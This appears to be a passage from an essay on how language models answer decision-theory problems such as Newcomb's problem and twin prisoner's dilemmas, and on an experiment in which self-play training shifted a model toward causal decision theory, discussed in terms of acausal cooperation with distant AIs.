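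Before asking about smoking, the author asked the models whether their answer to Newcomb's problem would change if the prize in the closed box were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes, while Grok 4 still took one. DeepSeek and Grok had both calculated that, with a 99% reliable predictor, taking one box is worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010. The author suspects that the models that switched were never reasoning from principle. That seems unfair to DeepSeek, since EDT itself recommends taking both boxes here unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok's answer is harder to defend, because at 99% reliability EDT, FDT and CDT all favour taking both. The test was small, and the models' stated confidence changed with the wording.

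The models may have learned their answers from human writing. A reader commenting on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, which reports a similar test from 2025, noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega" and discussed the problem in terms of CDT and EDT. That is how people write about it on LessWrong, an online forum where FDT is popular. If the models learned their views from such writing, we should expect them to agree with the people who wrote it, and their agreement is little evidence about an AI that another species trained on its own writing. Pilot results in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* also suggest that models cooperate with a twin less readily than they take one box, although the two problems have the same structure.

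Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained by playing against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. At each training step, the researchers collected 16 attempts at each of 32 versions of the game, scored every attempt by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

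This procedure rewards defecting. If eight of the 16 attempts cooperate, each cooperator averages about −0.07 points and each defector about 1.07. Defectors always score higher than cooperators in the same group, even though all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory, measured across 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. When asked 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi never answered "yes" before training and answered "yes" 18 times afterwards. The researchers chose a simple setting in which the effect would be easy to find. They say that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier in more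 general training with several agents, and that developers might easily be able to override it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be when training commercial models.

The experiment makes it harder to guess how many distant AIs reason evidentially, because that may depend on how their makers trained them. An AI that learned by competing against its own copies might give acausal arguments no weight, however intelligent it was. In the example with people and AIs, if a smaller share of the AIs reasoned evidentially, people would have fewer partners, but this wouldn't change whether an exchange is possible.

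Models and people can also agree without their choices being correlated. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 attempts when the same researchers asked. If a distant AI is just as certain to accept FDT, a person's decision can't make it more likely to do so. She could influence only what remains uncertain, such as how much the AI gives up for strangers' values. These tests don't measure that, since the other party in them is typically a predictor or a copy rather than an agent with different options and goals.

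People might have some influence on distant AIs even if the two reason quite differently. If a laboratory here stops rewarding models for defecting against their copies, that is evidence that similar laboratories elsewhere are doing the same, which will make their AIs more cooperative. This influence depends on the AIs' builders, who probably resemble people here much more than the AIs do. An AI is less likely to have a similar reason to help people in return. Its generosity could be evidence that its makers, and others like them, were generous too, but if it already knows how its makers trained it, it learns nothing more about them from its own choice.
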